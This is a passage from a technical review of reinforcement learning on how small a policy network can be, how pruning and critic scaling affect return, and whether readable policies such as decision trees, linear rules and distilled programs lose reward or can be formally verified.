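All these small actors learned from scratch, so a low return could mean either that the network can't express a better policy or that it never got the experience needed to find one. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro, 2025) reports experiments that help distinguish these explanations. They kept SAC's critics at full size and cut each of the actor's two layers from 256 units to 128, 32 or 8, which left 32%, 5% or 1% of its weights. Returns fell on every task tested from the DeepMind Control suite, another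 widely used set of simulated bodies.

During training, the actor is both the policy being improved and the collector of the data that both networks learn from. To see which role suffered when the actor was shrunk, the researchers trained a full-size actor on data gathered by smaller actors. The smaller the actor that gathered the data, the worse the full-size actor did. In the opposite experiment, the smallest actor learned from varying amounts of a full-size actor's data. On the tasks where shrinking had hurt most, more of this data generally helped, although training on it exclusively sometimes made things worse.

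Part of the cause seems to be that SAC, like TD3, uses the lower of two critics' estimates to avoid overestimating the value of actions. With small actors, the critics underestimated that value instead, and the actors varied their actions less, so they probably explored too little. Mastikhina and colleagues replaced the lower estimate with the average or the higher one. This one-line change raised the returns of small actors considerably, and on one hopping task they outperformed the ordinary full-size agent. Several ways of regularising the critic helped much less. For policies that act on camera images, the benefit of the same change was less clear.

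A small actor's return is thus a lower limit on the best return a network of that size can achieve. The return of 7,214 on HalfCheetah might rise with better data or a less pessimistic critic, and we can't tell from the three-size comparison how much of the gap would remain.

### Deleting weights from a large network

We can also train a large network and see how much of it can be removed. Pruning sets individual weights to zero, usually those already closest to zero. In *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Graesser, Evci and colleagues (2022) tested this on SAC and PPO with five MuJoCo robots, and on DQN, an algorithm for discrete actions, with 15 Atari video games. On average, they could remove 80% to 90% of the weights with minimal loss of performance. On the game Qbert, however, no method they tested matched the full network at any level of pruning.

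Their comparison of methods also helps distinguish what a small network can express from what it can learn. Starting with a full network and pruning it gradually gave some of the best results, while deleting random connections at the start and training what was left gave poor results, even though both procedures end with the same number of weights. A network that small can express the policy but has trouble learning it unless its connections are selected during training. Pruned networks also generally outperformed narrow, fully connected networks with the same number of parameters.

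*RNM-TD3* (2026) shows that the effect of removing weights depends heavily on the task and on the pattern of removal. It keeps at most N non-zero weights in every group of M in TD3's actor and critics throughout training. Some chips can process this regular pattern faster. With three quarters of the weights removed, returns ranged from 90% of the full network's on HalfCheetah to 107% on Ant. With seven eighths removed, they were 86% on Ant, 72% on HalfCheetah, 58% on Walker2d and 28% on Humanoid.

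The Humanoid result is not a hard limit, because an unstructured method in the same comparison kept 102% of the return with about as few weights. The paper's explanation is that a rigid pattern can cut the path from an important sensor reading, such as a knee angle, to the motors that depend on it. On HalfCheetah, by contrast, all four methods lost return at this level, keeping between 68% and 81%.

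These experiments thin the critics as well, so they understate how far one can prune a policy. Graesser and colleagues varied how a fixed number of parameters was split between SAC's actor and critics. The actor normally gets about a third. Reducing its share to 10% rarely affected the return, but leaving only 10% to 20% for the critics lowered it greatly. In *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), pruning only the actor improved an agent learning many robot-arm tasks and left fewer of the actor's units inactive.

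*Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds meaningless inputs to the robots' sensor readings until 90% of the inputs are noise. On Walker2d, a full TD3 actor with 110,592 weights scored 3,555. A sparse actor with 22,118 weights scored 4,061, and one with 5,529 scored 2,677. Some of the larger sparse actor's advantage probably comes from disconnecting the noise inputs. *Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) reports smaller reductions on HalfCheetah and Hopper, where the deployed networks were less than half the size of the baseline.

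Even 5,529 weights are too many to read, and removing weights doesn't necessarily remove units. A network with two 256-unit layers can lose most of its connections and still have hundreds of units that switch on or off, dividing up the state space. Pruning therefore shows how much of a network was unnecessary more than it helps us interpret what remains.

### Why networks are growing anyway

Although policies can be so small, recent research has gained a lot from larger networks. Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, trained over 15,000 agents to study the effect of enlarging SAC's critic. They tried critics from 0.55 million to 26 million parameters and found that the gains levelled off near 5 million. The resulting algorithm, BRO, has a critic of about that size, seven times the average for SAC. A fast version of BRO took about as much computing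 time as SAC and performed 400% better over 40 tasks. BRO was also the first algorithm without a learned model of the environment to come close to the best possible performance on simulated dogs and humanoids.

These gains depended on design choices as well as size. On the dog tasks, BRO achieved a return of 764 with its own architecture, which normalises the values in each layer, and 167 with a plain network. BRO also averages its critics' estimates instead of taking the lower one, the same change that improved the performance of small actors.

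The extra parameters help in the critic. Nauman and colleagues found that a larger actor didn't improve performance and sometimes reduced it. *SimBa* (2024) reached the same conclusion with a different architecture, which gives the input a direct linear path to the output and adds nonlinear corrections. On humanoid and dog tasks, this architecture raised SAC's average return by 570 points, out of a maximum of 1,000. Widening or deepening the critic generally improved performance further, while doing the same to the actor tended to reduce it.

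By default, SimBa's actor has one block of width 128 and its critic has two of width 512. Each block expands its input fourfold and shrinks it again, so it has about 8 × width² weights. The actor's block therefore has about 131,000 weights, and the critic's two blocks have about 4.2 million, or 32 times as many. After training, the agent needs only the actor.

Mysore and colleagues plausibly suggest that the difference arises because a critic has to capture how the robot's physics turns actions into later rewards, while an actor only has to move towards whatever the critic rates highly. The toy problem is a small example of this, since its policy is a straight line and its value function has a peak. For harder tasks the explanation is still a hypothesis, but the pruning and scaling experiments are both consistent with it.

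Two lines of scaling research are less clear on this point. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Javali and colleagues (2025) trained agents to reach commanded goals without rewards or demonstrations, using networks of up to 1,024 layers instead of the usual two to five. Performance improved by a factor of 2 to 50, and the deeper agents learned new kinds of behaviour. These gains are for the whole agent and don't separate the effect of the actor's depth from that of the critic's. Vincze and colleagues mention mixtures of experts in passing, as another route to larger networks. When the aim is scale, the "experts" are blocks of a neural network and needn't be any easier to interpret than the rest of it.

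### Where the size is not just a by-product

For robots with a few dozen sensor readings and one steady gait to learn, the actor seems to be large mostly because of how it is trained. Designers usually give the actor and the critic the same layers, although it is the critic that benefits, and a wide actor gathers better data while it learns. On Walker2d, Ant, Hopper and Swimmer, networks with a few hundred to a few thousand parameters come close to the large network's return or exceed it. These small networks had to learn from scratch, so the policies themselves could well be simpler still.

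It is less clear whether a small network is enough for HalfCheetah, where the reward rises with speed and has no obvious ceiling. Small actors lost a sixth to a quarter of the return in two separate studies, and pruned agents lost similar amounts. Better training might close some of that gap. Copying a good large policy into a small network would be a more direct test, because the small network would not need to explore. *RNM-TD3* cites early work of this kind that made networks up to 15 times smaller without losing performance.

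The case for a large actor is stronger when the policy must handle varied situations, as the walker that starts on the ground did, or extract information from images. Agents such as DQN have no separate actor. They choose the action with the highest estimated value, so the network that estimates values is the policy, and we can't ignore its size after training. Gradual pruning still works well on such agents. *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (2024) reports gains from it on Atari games, starting from networks three times the usual width.

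Even when a small network is enough, it may not be easy to interpret. The medium Walker2d actor has 1,842 parameters instead of 73,484, but a first layer of 30 ReLU units with 17 inputs can form up to 880 million activation patterns, by Hanin and Rolnick's formula. The robot will encounter only a tiny fraction of them, but a reader would still have to work out which ones, and what the policy does in each.

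## Does a readable policy earn less reward?

Making a policy readable means restricting it to a form that a person can follow, such as a small decision tree or a short formula. The return lost to this restriction is separate from the return lost by shrinking a network, because shrinking can reduce return and still leave a policy that nobody can read.

In principle, the best readable policy can't earn more reward than the best network, because a large enough network can reproduce almost any small tree or formula. Researchers disagree about how large the gap is on real tasks and whether training finds the best policy of either kind.

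### The case for a trade-off and the case against

The common view is that readable models perform worse because they lack the complexity that hard problems need. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) traces this view to an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Supporting examples are easy to find. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) compares four classifiers trained on the same data. The ordinary decision tree was the easiest to read and the least accurate. A neural network and a "soft" tree, whose branches blend into each other, were much more accurate, but each had over 400 parameters and was hard or impossible to interpret.

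Rudin and colleagues call the choice between accuracy and interpretability a false dichotomy. They argue that someone who can read a model notices and fixes errors in the data or the objective, so the next version is more accurate. They also argue that complicated models are often no more accurate than simple ones. The COMPAS reoffending score, for example, can need more than 130 variables, yet it seems no more accurate than a very small decision tree using a couple of them.

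This relies on the idea of a Rashomon set, the set of all models whose error is close to the lowest achievable. Suppose the set is large enough to contain a complicated model and every model sufficiently similar to it. If simple models can approximate complicated ones that closely, the set also contains at least one simple model. To test roughly whether the set is large, Rudin and colleagues suggest training several very different kinds of model and seeing if they perform about equally well.

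They concede that extremely small models nearly always lose some accuracy, but argue that interpretability is not the same as sparsity. This distinction is fair, but it helps less with policies than with other models, since a three-rule controller is readable largely because it is small.

The Rashomon argument also needs care in reinforcement learning, because a policy that acts like a good one may still earn much less. *ReShap* (2026) gives an example from LunarLander, where a spacecraft must land gently. A decision tree chose the same action as the original network in 78% of states, and logistic regression, a simpler model based on weighted sums, did so in 73%. But the tree earned 46% of the network's return, while the regression earned 198%. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) trained several policies on the same expert's data and used formal checks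 to show that differently built policies can behave identically, but this doesn't mean that any of them is simple.

In 2021, Rudin and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, there were "no general interpretable well-performing methods for deep reinforcement learning". One system that expressed policies as short programs did slightly worse than the networks it copied. Rudin and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because copying is a poor way to find a good program or because no good short program existed. One of the open problems they listed was when a readable policy can match a black box.

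### An optimal tree for every maze

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, answered that question for one family of tasks. Their maze is a grid in d dimensions with k box-shaped obstacles, whose sides line up with the axes. The agent moves one square at a time along one axis and has to reach the goal in as few moves as possible. They proved that every such maze has an optimal policy in the form of a decision tree with depth

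O(log k + 2^d)

Depth is the largest number of questions between the top of the tree and an action, and the O means "up to a constant factor".

The proof is easiest to follow in two dimensions. Extending the sides of every obstacle across the whole maze, and drawing two more lines through the goal, divides the maze into rectangles. Any rectangle outside the obstacles is clear. Inside a clear rectangle, the order of horizontal and vertical moves doesn't affect the length of a route, so there is always a shortest route that leaves through a corner. A planner therefore only has to find the shortest routes between corners, which is a small, standard problem.

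The tree first finds the agent's rectangle by binary search, over the vertical lines and then the horizontal ones. It then picks the corner with the shortest total distance from the agent to the corner and on to the goal.

With 100 obstacles, there can be 201 lines in each direction and 202 × 202 = 40,804 rectangles. Finding the column takes eight questions, finding the row takes eight more, and choosing among four corners takes three comparisons, so each action takes about 19 questions. The theorem therefore guarantees that each decision is quick to trace, but not that anyone can understand the whole policy, since the tree may have tens of thousands of leaves.

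Its assumptions are also far from robotics. The algorithm needs a complete map of the obstacles, and moves must either be reliable or fail with the same probability everywhere. Each question can be about a weighted sum of the coordinates, which is harder to read than a question about one coordinate. The term 2^d is only 4 or 8 in a two- or three-dimensional maze, but 131,072 in 17 dimensions, the number of inputs Walker2d has. Mansour and colleagues leave open whether the result extends beyond mazes. For games such as Go, they say only that it is unknown how much reward a readable policy must give up, since a good one may exist that nobody has found.

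### The exact price on small tasks

Vos and Verwer measured how much reward a readable policy gives up on 13 small tasks, each with at most 2,424 states. They limited the policy to a decision tree of depth 3, which has seven questions and eight leaves, and used an optimisation program to choose the questions and actions that maximise return. The program also computes an upper bound on the return of any tree of that size, so a tree that reaches the bound is provably the best of that size.

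The table shows some of the results after at most two hours of computing. A score of 0 matches random actions, and a score of 1 matches the optimal policy with no size limit. For comparison, Vos and Verwer also trained trees of the same depth to imitate the optimal policy.

| Task | States | Tree trained by imitation | Tree optimised for return | Proved the best of its size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
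| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Robot in a 5×5×5 grid | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Frozen lake, 4×4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | yes |
| Frozen lake, 8×8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | yes |
| Frozen lake, 12×12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no |
| XOR (a two-input puzzle) | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | yes |
| Noughts and crosses | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no |

On eight of the 13 tasks, the optimised tree came close to the optimal policy. On the two smaller frozen lakes, where the agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole, the best possible depth-3 tree falls short of optimal play by 4% and 5% of the gap between random and optimal play. For tasks marked "no" in the last column, the score gives only an upper limit on the loss, because a better tree may exist. On noughts and crosses, for example, the search ran out of time with a tree that scored 0.43, although the imitation tree scored 0.80.

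The imitation column shows the risk of judging a readable policy by how well it copies a complicated one. On the largest lake, the imitating tree used some of its few leaves to copy the optimal policy's moves in an area the tree never reached, and it fell into holes elsewhere. Optimising for return avoids this waste, but it requires a complete table of what every action does in every state, which a robot's designers don't have.

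Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) reduced tree size further in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*. On a task with 1.5 million states, they made an existing tree 90% smaller and lost only 1% of the optimal performance, though a tenth of a very large tree can still be too much to read.

### Readability needs a measure too

All these studies measure return carefully but use crude standards for readability. Vos and Verwer fix the tree depth at 3 and admit that the right limit is debatable. Mansour and colleagues treat a shallow tree as interpretable by definition. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) object in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that this leaves the claim of "no trade-off" unsupported, because nobody checked whether people could interpret the trees.

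Parameter count is the usual substitute for a direct measure of readability, but policies of different kinds can have the same count and not be equally easy to follow. In a balanced tree with 1,023 questions, reaching an action takes only ten of them. In a network with 1,023 weights, it takes all of them except any that lead out of units that are off. The tree's next action is therefore much easier to predict, even though the counts are the same.

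Another substitute is verification time, which is how long a computer takes to prove that a policy never chooses certain actions in certain states. Kohler and colleagues criticise earlier work that concluded from verification times that trees are more interpretable than networks. Verifying trees requires very different software from verifying networks, so differences in time partly reflect the software. Comparisons of running speed have a similar flaw if one policy uses fast array operations or a graphics processor and the other runs one instruction at a time.

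### Forty thousand copied policies

Kohler and colleagues tried to compare every kind of policy on equal terms. They took trained networks from a public collection and used several imitation methods to distill them into about 40,000 simpler policies. DAgger, which gathers data from the copy's own mistakes, generally worked better than plain copying. About 35,000 of the policies were for classic control tasks such as the mountain car, 5,000 for MuJoCo robots and 400 for Atari games, where the policies received the positions of objects instead of raw pixels.

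The copies were of four types: linear policies, ordinary decision trees, oblique trees (which can combine several inputs in one test), and ReLU networks with two hidden layers. The trees had 4 to 128 nodes, and the networks had 2 to 16 units per layer.

They then "unfolded" each policy, which means they rewrote it as plain Python code with every operation spelled out in order. Their example is a linear policy for a version of the mountain car with three actions. It computes a score for each action and takes the highest:

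left = 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

no push = −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630

right = −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

When the car is at rest at x = −0.5, the scores are 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the policy pushes right. Once the car is rolling back at v = −0.01, left scores 0.40 and right scores 0.35, so the policy pushes left. Each decision takes six multiplications, six additions and two comparisons, and the unfolded code contains exactly those steps.

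Each unfolded policy received two scores, based on two senses of Lipton's simulatability. The time to compute one action stands in for the effort of working it out by hand, and the code's size in bytes stands in for the effort of reading the whole policy. Without unfolding, policies of the same type scored almost the same however many parameters they had.

The most readable type of policy differs between the two scores. Trees score better than networks on time, but a network can score better on size than a tree with a similar number of parameters, because a tree's code includes all the branches that a given decision skips.

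To study the trade-off between return and readability, Kohler and colleagues took the highest-return policy of each type on each task and ran it for another 100 episodes. No type was best on every task: a small network offered the best combination of return and readability on LunarLander, and a tree did on the video game Pong. LunarLander policies could also be made simpler, up to a point, without losing return. On Pong, the more complex copies failed where simpler ones succeeded. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise.

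None of the policies Kohler and colleagues tried solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 state variables. This is weak evidence about whether a readable Seaquest policy exists, because all the candidates were fairly small copies of one kind of network. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and repeatedly revise Python programs that play Atari games. The programs were competitive with deep reinforcement learning and took 52% to 98% less training time. However, Kuang and colleagues describe the programs as readable by design, which is the kind of claim Kohler and colleagues wanted to test.

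Kohler and colleagues also asked which features of a task predict how readable its good policies are. In their statistical model of seven features, the number of state variables was the most important, with 81% of the total importance for predicting running time and 36% for code size. I would read the first figure cautiously, because a weighted sum over 180 inputs takes longer to compute than one over four, even on an easy task, so part of the result follows from using running time as the measure. The analysis also covered only 16 tasks.

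### A solved task can still have a price

Whether these experiments show a trade-off depends heavily on what counts as success. Kohler and colleagues call a task solved when the return passes a threshold, and they lowered some thresholds that seemed too strict, especially for the MuJoCo robots. The HalfCheetah threshold is 3,000, but large networks earn three or four times as much.

Ringer and Tokic (2026) used the same distillation method in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* and reported the returns side by side. Their trees could have up to 1,024 leaves.

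| Task | Network | Tree copied from it |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, continuous | 94 | 94 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 | 488 |
| LunarLander, discrete actions | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander, continuous actions | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The HalfCheetah tree scores well above the 3,000 threshold but earns 44% less return than the network. The Walker2d tree passes Ringer and Tokic's threshold of 1,500 but would fail the 2,000 that Kohler and colleagues use. On these two robots, even trees that were much too big to read lost a lot of return. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves probably caused the loss. An ordinary tree also has to approximate smooth motion in steps, with one fixed action per leaf, so the result may apply more to this form of policy than to readable policies in general. Linear policies with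 108 numbers did much better on Walker2d in experiments by Mania and colleagues.

The LunarLander tree beat a poorly trained network, which scored below 200, the usual threshold for solving that task. This result doesn't show that readability improves performance, and the 198% in *ReShap* may have a similar explanation.

Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees, testing the return after each step. On most tasks, the return held steady at first and then dropped sharply. The CartPole tree kept its performance with only six leaves. This suggests that a policy can often be made much simpler without losing reward, but that simplifying it below a certain size sharply reduces the reward.

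*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reported that tree programs matched the networks they copied. The later 40,000-policy study, by several of the same researchers, found that copies almost always matched the original on classic control tasks but on average fell short on the robots and Atari games. That average includes some tiny policies that nobody would expect to do well.

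### What running time and code size leave out

A computer's running time is an odd measure of human effort. In plain Python, multiplying 0.763 by 0.512 takes about as long as checking which is larger, but a person can do the check at a glance and needs pencil and paper for the multiplication. The time score therefore probably understates how much easier a tree is to follow than a formula or a network.

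A more serious problem is that neither score depends on what the inputs mean. Suppose another network first compresses a camera image into ten numbers, and the policy is "if number 7 is above 0.3, turn left". The code is short and runs quickly, so it scores very well, but nobody can say what number 7 stands for. In Lipton's terms, the scores measure simulatability but not decomposability. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because they used inputs with clear meanings, such as speeds and object positions.

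Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are proxies for simulatability. They argue that studies with people are expensive, that the answer depends on who the readers are and what they need, and that researchers need some way to compare thousands of policies. They also note that the scores agree with findings from such studies, for example that trees are easier to understand than equations and that size matters within one type of model. This is reasonable support, but those studies tested classification models, not controllers. Agreement with them was also the reason for preferring unfolded code, so it isn't a fully independent check.

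As a second check, they measured verification time. For each task, they generated 500 random questions of the form "is there a state in this range for which the policy chooses an action in that range?" A useful question would be whether the lander ever fires its engine towards the ground when close to landing. They kept only the cases where the answer was no, since those are the proofs of safety. To avoid comparing different software, they tested only ReLU networks. Verification time fell roughly exponentially as the networks became more readable by either score.

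This is useful to a safety engineer, who can expect proofs for small networks to take far less work. It is weaker support for the scores. A bigger network takes longer to run, needs more code to write out and is harder to verify, so the three measures would rise together even if none of them was related to human understanding. The test also left out trees and linear policies, so it can't confirm the comparisons between policy types.

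Both scores also measure a single decision or a static text, while a controller acts hundreds of times in a run. When Kohler and colleagues added up the running time over whole episodes, the trade-offs stayed the same. *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026) proposes treating time as a separate dimension of interpretability. Its trees choose a chunk of actions at once, so a reader has fewer decisions to follow.

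### Language models as readers

*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) uses GPT-4 to measure how readable a program is. One copy of the model explains the program in ordinary language, without going through it line by line. A second copy tries to rebuild the program from the explanation alone, and a third checks the explanation for programming jargon. The score is how closely the rebuilt program's behaviour matches the original's.

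They first tested this on ten simple tasks, such as sorting a list. Each task had a clear program and a deliberately baffling one from a contest for unreadable code. The clear programs all scored 1 and the baffling ones all scored 0. One of the baffling programs is only about a third as long as its clear counterpart, so a measure based on code size would have rated it the more readable of the two.

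Bashir and colleagues then scored 20 computer-written policies for a strategy game. The rebuilt policies chose the same action as the originals 94% to 95% of the time. Agreement fell to 87% when they added useless lines to the originals, and to 73% when they added more. A different policy picked at random from the same set also agreed with the original 73% of the time, so by then the explanations contained almost no information specific to the original policy.

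Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may have more information about a game than the people who need to read the policy, and that developers shouldn't train policies to maximise the score. Kohler and colleagues object that querying language models is too inefficient for large experiments. The method may also fail to detect meaningless inputs, since a model can pass on "if number 7 is above 0.3" accurately without any information about what number 7 represents.

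Newer work also uses language models. *ORCAID*, for instance, adds a language model's judgement to its parameter counts. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found a serious weakness in a related method, in which a language model reads an explanation of a text classifier and then predicts the classifier's answers. On several datasets, the language model predicted over 70% of the answers correctly without an explanation. Always giving the true label would have scored 50%, because the researchers had chosen test cases that the classifier got wrong half the time. Explanations added little, apparently because the language model mostly solved the task itself.

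The same thing could easily happen with policies. A language model trained on text about the mountain car will predict that the car should back up first, whether or not it can interpret the controller it is given. Bashir and colleagues partly guarded against this by asking for a game program without any explanation, and the results were much less like the originals. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more heavily on cases where the classifier makes mistakes. For a controller, those would be states where it does something a knowledgeable observer wouldn't expect, which are also the states an investigator most needs to understand.

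## Can the network be copied into a tree, a formula or a program?

Many readable controllers begin as copies of a network. An engineer trains the network by ordinary reinforcement learning, runs it, and records each state along with the network's action in that state. The engineer then fits a simpler model to these pairs, uses it to control the robot, and measures the return. Fitting recorded actions is much easier than learning from reward, because each recorded action gives the simpler model the output to copy for one state.

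Behaviour cloning, the simplest version, uses only states that the network visited. The trouble is that the copy will visit others.

### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a run lasts T steps and each step receives a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let e be the fraction of states recorded from the network's runs in which the copy chooses a different action. If e = 0.01 and T = 100, copying errors can add as much as 100 points to the penalty for a run, although one mistake per hundred recorded steps might suggest an increase of only about one point.

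A racing car's copied controller might turn the wrong way on the first step of every run but match the network in every other recorded state. It is wrong on one step in 100, so e is still 0.01. But the wrong turn takes the car off the road, and the training data contain no off-road states. In the worst case, the car loses a full point on every remaining step.

In general, the chance of at least one mistake during a run is at most e × T, and a mistake can cost up to T points. The expected loss is therefore at most

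e × T × T = 0.01 × 100 × 100 = 100 points

The loss is smaller if the mistakes are spread evenly over the run. The copy then completes 37% of its runs without a mistake, and even if every first mistake is disastrous, it loses about 37 points on average. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that some problems reach the quadratic growth in T, so no better bound holds for cloning in general.

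Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The first round is ordinary cloning. In each later round, the copy controls the robot, and the engineer records what the network would have done in every state the copy reaches. The engineer adds these state-action pairs to all the earlier ones and fits a new copy to the whole collection. After the last round, the engineer keeps whichever copy performed best in validation. If a copy drives the car off the road, the next copy's training data therefore includes how the network would steer back.

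To see why this helps, imagine that the copy controls only the first step of a run and the network controls the other 99. Next, let the copy control the first two steps, then three, and so on up to 100. Each change hands one more step to the copy, in a state that the copy itself reached. If the copy chooses the network's action there, the cost stays the same. If it chooses another action, the cost rises by at most u, the most that one wrong action can cost when the network takes over straight afterwards. If e now stands for the copy's error rate in the states it visits itself, the T changes add up to at most

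u × e × T = u × 0.01 × 100 = u points

If the network can recover from any mistake after losing two points, the copy loses at most two points per run. If a mistake topples a robot that can't get up, u is close to 100 and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. DAgger's bound also includes a small constant and assumes about u × T rounds of training. Most importantly, it assumes that some copy of the chosen form can closely match the network across all the states collected during training, which may not be possible for a very small tree or formula.

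Two tasks in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* illustrate the role of u. Small errors do little harm on the mountain car, and plain cloning was enough to produce a good linear policy. On an inverted pendulum, errors quickly compound until the pole falls, and the cloned policy could be improved more.

### When the copy is too simple to match

More recently, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning does much better with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a copy heavily for giving a low probability to the network's action. When the original policy is deterministic and uses the same rule at every step, the reward lost by cloning this way grows only in proportion to T. Without further assumptions, querying the network during the copy's runs, as DAgger does, can't improve on this. In their Walker2d experiments, the copy's shortfall, as a share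 of the available reward, didn't grow with the length of the run.

This result requires the set of possible copies to include the original policy. That is reasonable when one network copies another of the same shape, but a tree with 20 leaves can't exactly reproduce a network with 70,000 parameters. A readable copy has to make some mistakes. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) points out that the learner has to interact with the environment to find out which ones seriously hurt performance.

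*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) introduces OVI, an algorithm for this situation. Like DAgger, OVI queries the network along the copy's own runs, but it doesn't try to reproduce every action. It only needs a model that can represent the value of each action under the original policy. This model can be much simpler than the policy itself, for instance when the network chooses arbitrarily between equally good actions. The paper also proves that no method can achieve this from recorded runs alone without stronger assumptions. In experiments with an original network 64 units wide, OVI outperformed both cloning and DAgger, and its advantage was largest when the copy was much narrower than the original. However, the version with the theoretical guarantee learns a separate rule for each time step, which makes the result harder to read.

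Continuous actions are harder to copy exactly. The bounds above count each action as either right or wrong, but a copy will almost never output exactly the same torque as the network. It might give 0.412 where the network gives 0.413. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error of a simple, smooth copy can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the physics and the original controller are both stable. A deviation that grows by 10% per step is nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. If the physics is unstable, no method that learns only from recorded runs can rule out exponential growth.

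This may help explain why Wabartha and Pineau's 32-unit copies of a policy for a running cheetah failed, since the copies were small, had continuous actions and learned from a fixed collection of states.

### Trees that concentrate on costly states

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an example in which the copy that agrees most with the original policy earns far less than one that rarely agrees with it. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The best policy walks left and takes an exit just before the end, which earns T points. A policy that always walks left agrees with it everywhere except at the exit, but earns nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere, but reaches a reward at the other end that is less than one point smaller than T.

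Their method, VIPER, therefore gives more weight to states where a wrong action is expensive. It adapts DAgger by using the original network's estimates of future reward. The weight of a state s is

weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Here V(s) is the expected return if the network continues from s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and then follows the network. If the worst push would lower the expected return by 2 points when a pole is nearly upright and by 150 points when it is about to fall, the second state has 75 times the weight of the first. In each round, VIPER draws a new training set from the collected pairs in proportion to these weights and fits an ordinary decision tree to it. For networks without Q estimates, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action.

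This weighting made the trees much smaller on the video game Pong. The inputs were the positions and velocities of the ball and paddle. Scores range from −21 to 21, and the original network always scored 21. The table gives the smallest tree that reached each score, counting both questions and leaves as nodes.

| Score | VIPER | DAgger without weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
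| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

Going from 20 to 21 points takes a tree six times as large, so a reader who only wants to know how the policy plays Pong would probably do better with the 127-node tree.

Vos and Verwer's comparison with optimised trees showed that VIPER's trees are good but not the best possible for their size. DAgger's guarantee doesn't extend to trees because it requires a convex loss, which tree fitting lacks.

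### What Bastani and colleagues proved

VIPER's main purpose was verification, which is possible because a tree consists of simple comparisons. Bastani and colleagues built a toy version of Pong in which the opponent is a wall and the agent loses if the ball gets past its paddle. Over 50 runs, the network and a 31-node tree copied from it both played perfectly for the full 250 steps.

They then tried to prove that the tree never loses. They only needed to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps, since the same argument then applies again. Each leaf of the tree assigns the paddle a fixed action, and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces, so the claim reduces to a long list of linear inequalities. A standard solver can check whether any starting state violates them.

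The solver found one. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added a question at the top so that it would choose a safer action there. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses, assuming the ball keeps a minimum vertical speed. Making the paddle slightly longer also fixed the problem. Each check took under five seconds.

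This is a strong argument for readable controllers. The fault hadn't shown up in fifty perfect runs, and an engineer could repair it by hand without retraining. The original network didn't have this fault, but nobody could tell whether it had others.

The other proofs are narrower. For a tree that balances a pole on a moving cart, Bastani and colleagues used the solver to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, under a linear approximation of the physics. They also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the pole settles into the upright position from any nearby state. Neither the tree nor the network was stable. Both still had perfect scores, because the score only requires that the pole doesn't fall. To prove stability, they had to copy a different controller, designed by classical control methods, into a tree with a single question and a linear rule in each leaf. The proof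 covers states within 0.03 of upright.

For the full game of Pong they had no equations of motion, so they measured how far a given state could change before the tree's action changed. This took under three seconds per state. On five of the same states, a leading tool for neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four and timed out on the fifth. The comparison is rough because the network tested was not the one the tree was copied from.

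### Why trees grow large on smooth control

Each leaf holds one fixed action, so a tree for smooth control needs more leaves as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the right force is the average of the inputs, each ranging from −1 to 1, and we accept errors of up to 0.05. With one input, each leaf can cover an interval of length 0.1, so the tree needs 20 leaves. With two inputs, the leaves are rectangles and the tree needs at least 20 × 20 = 400. With 17 inputs, it needs at least 20¹⁷, or about 10²². A single linear rule would reproduce this behaviour exactly with 17 weights.

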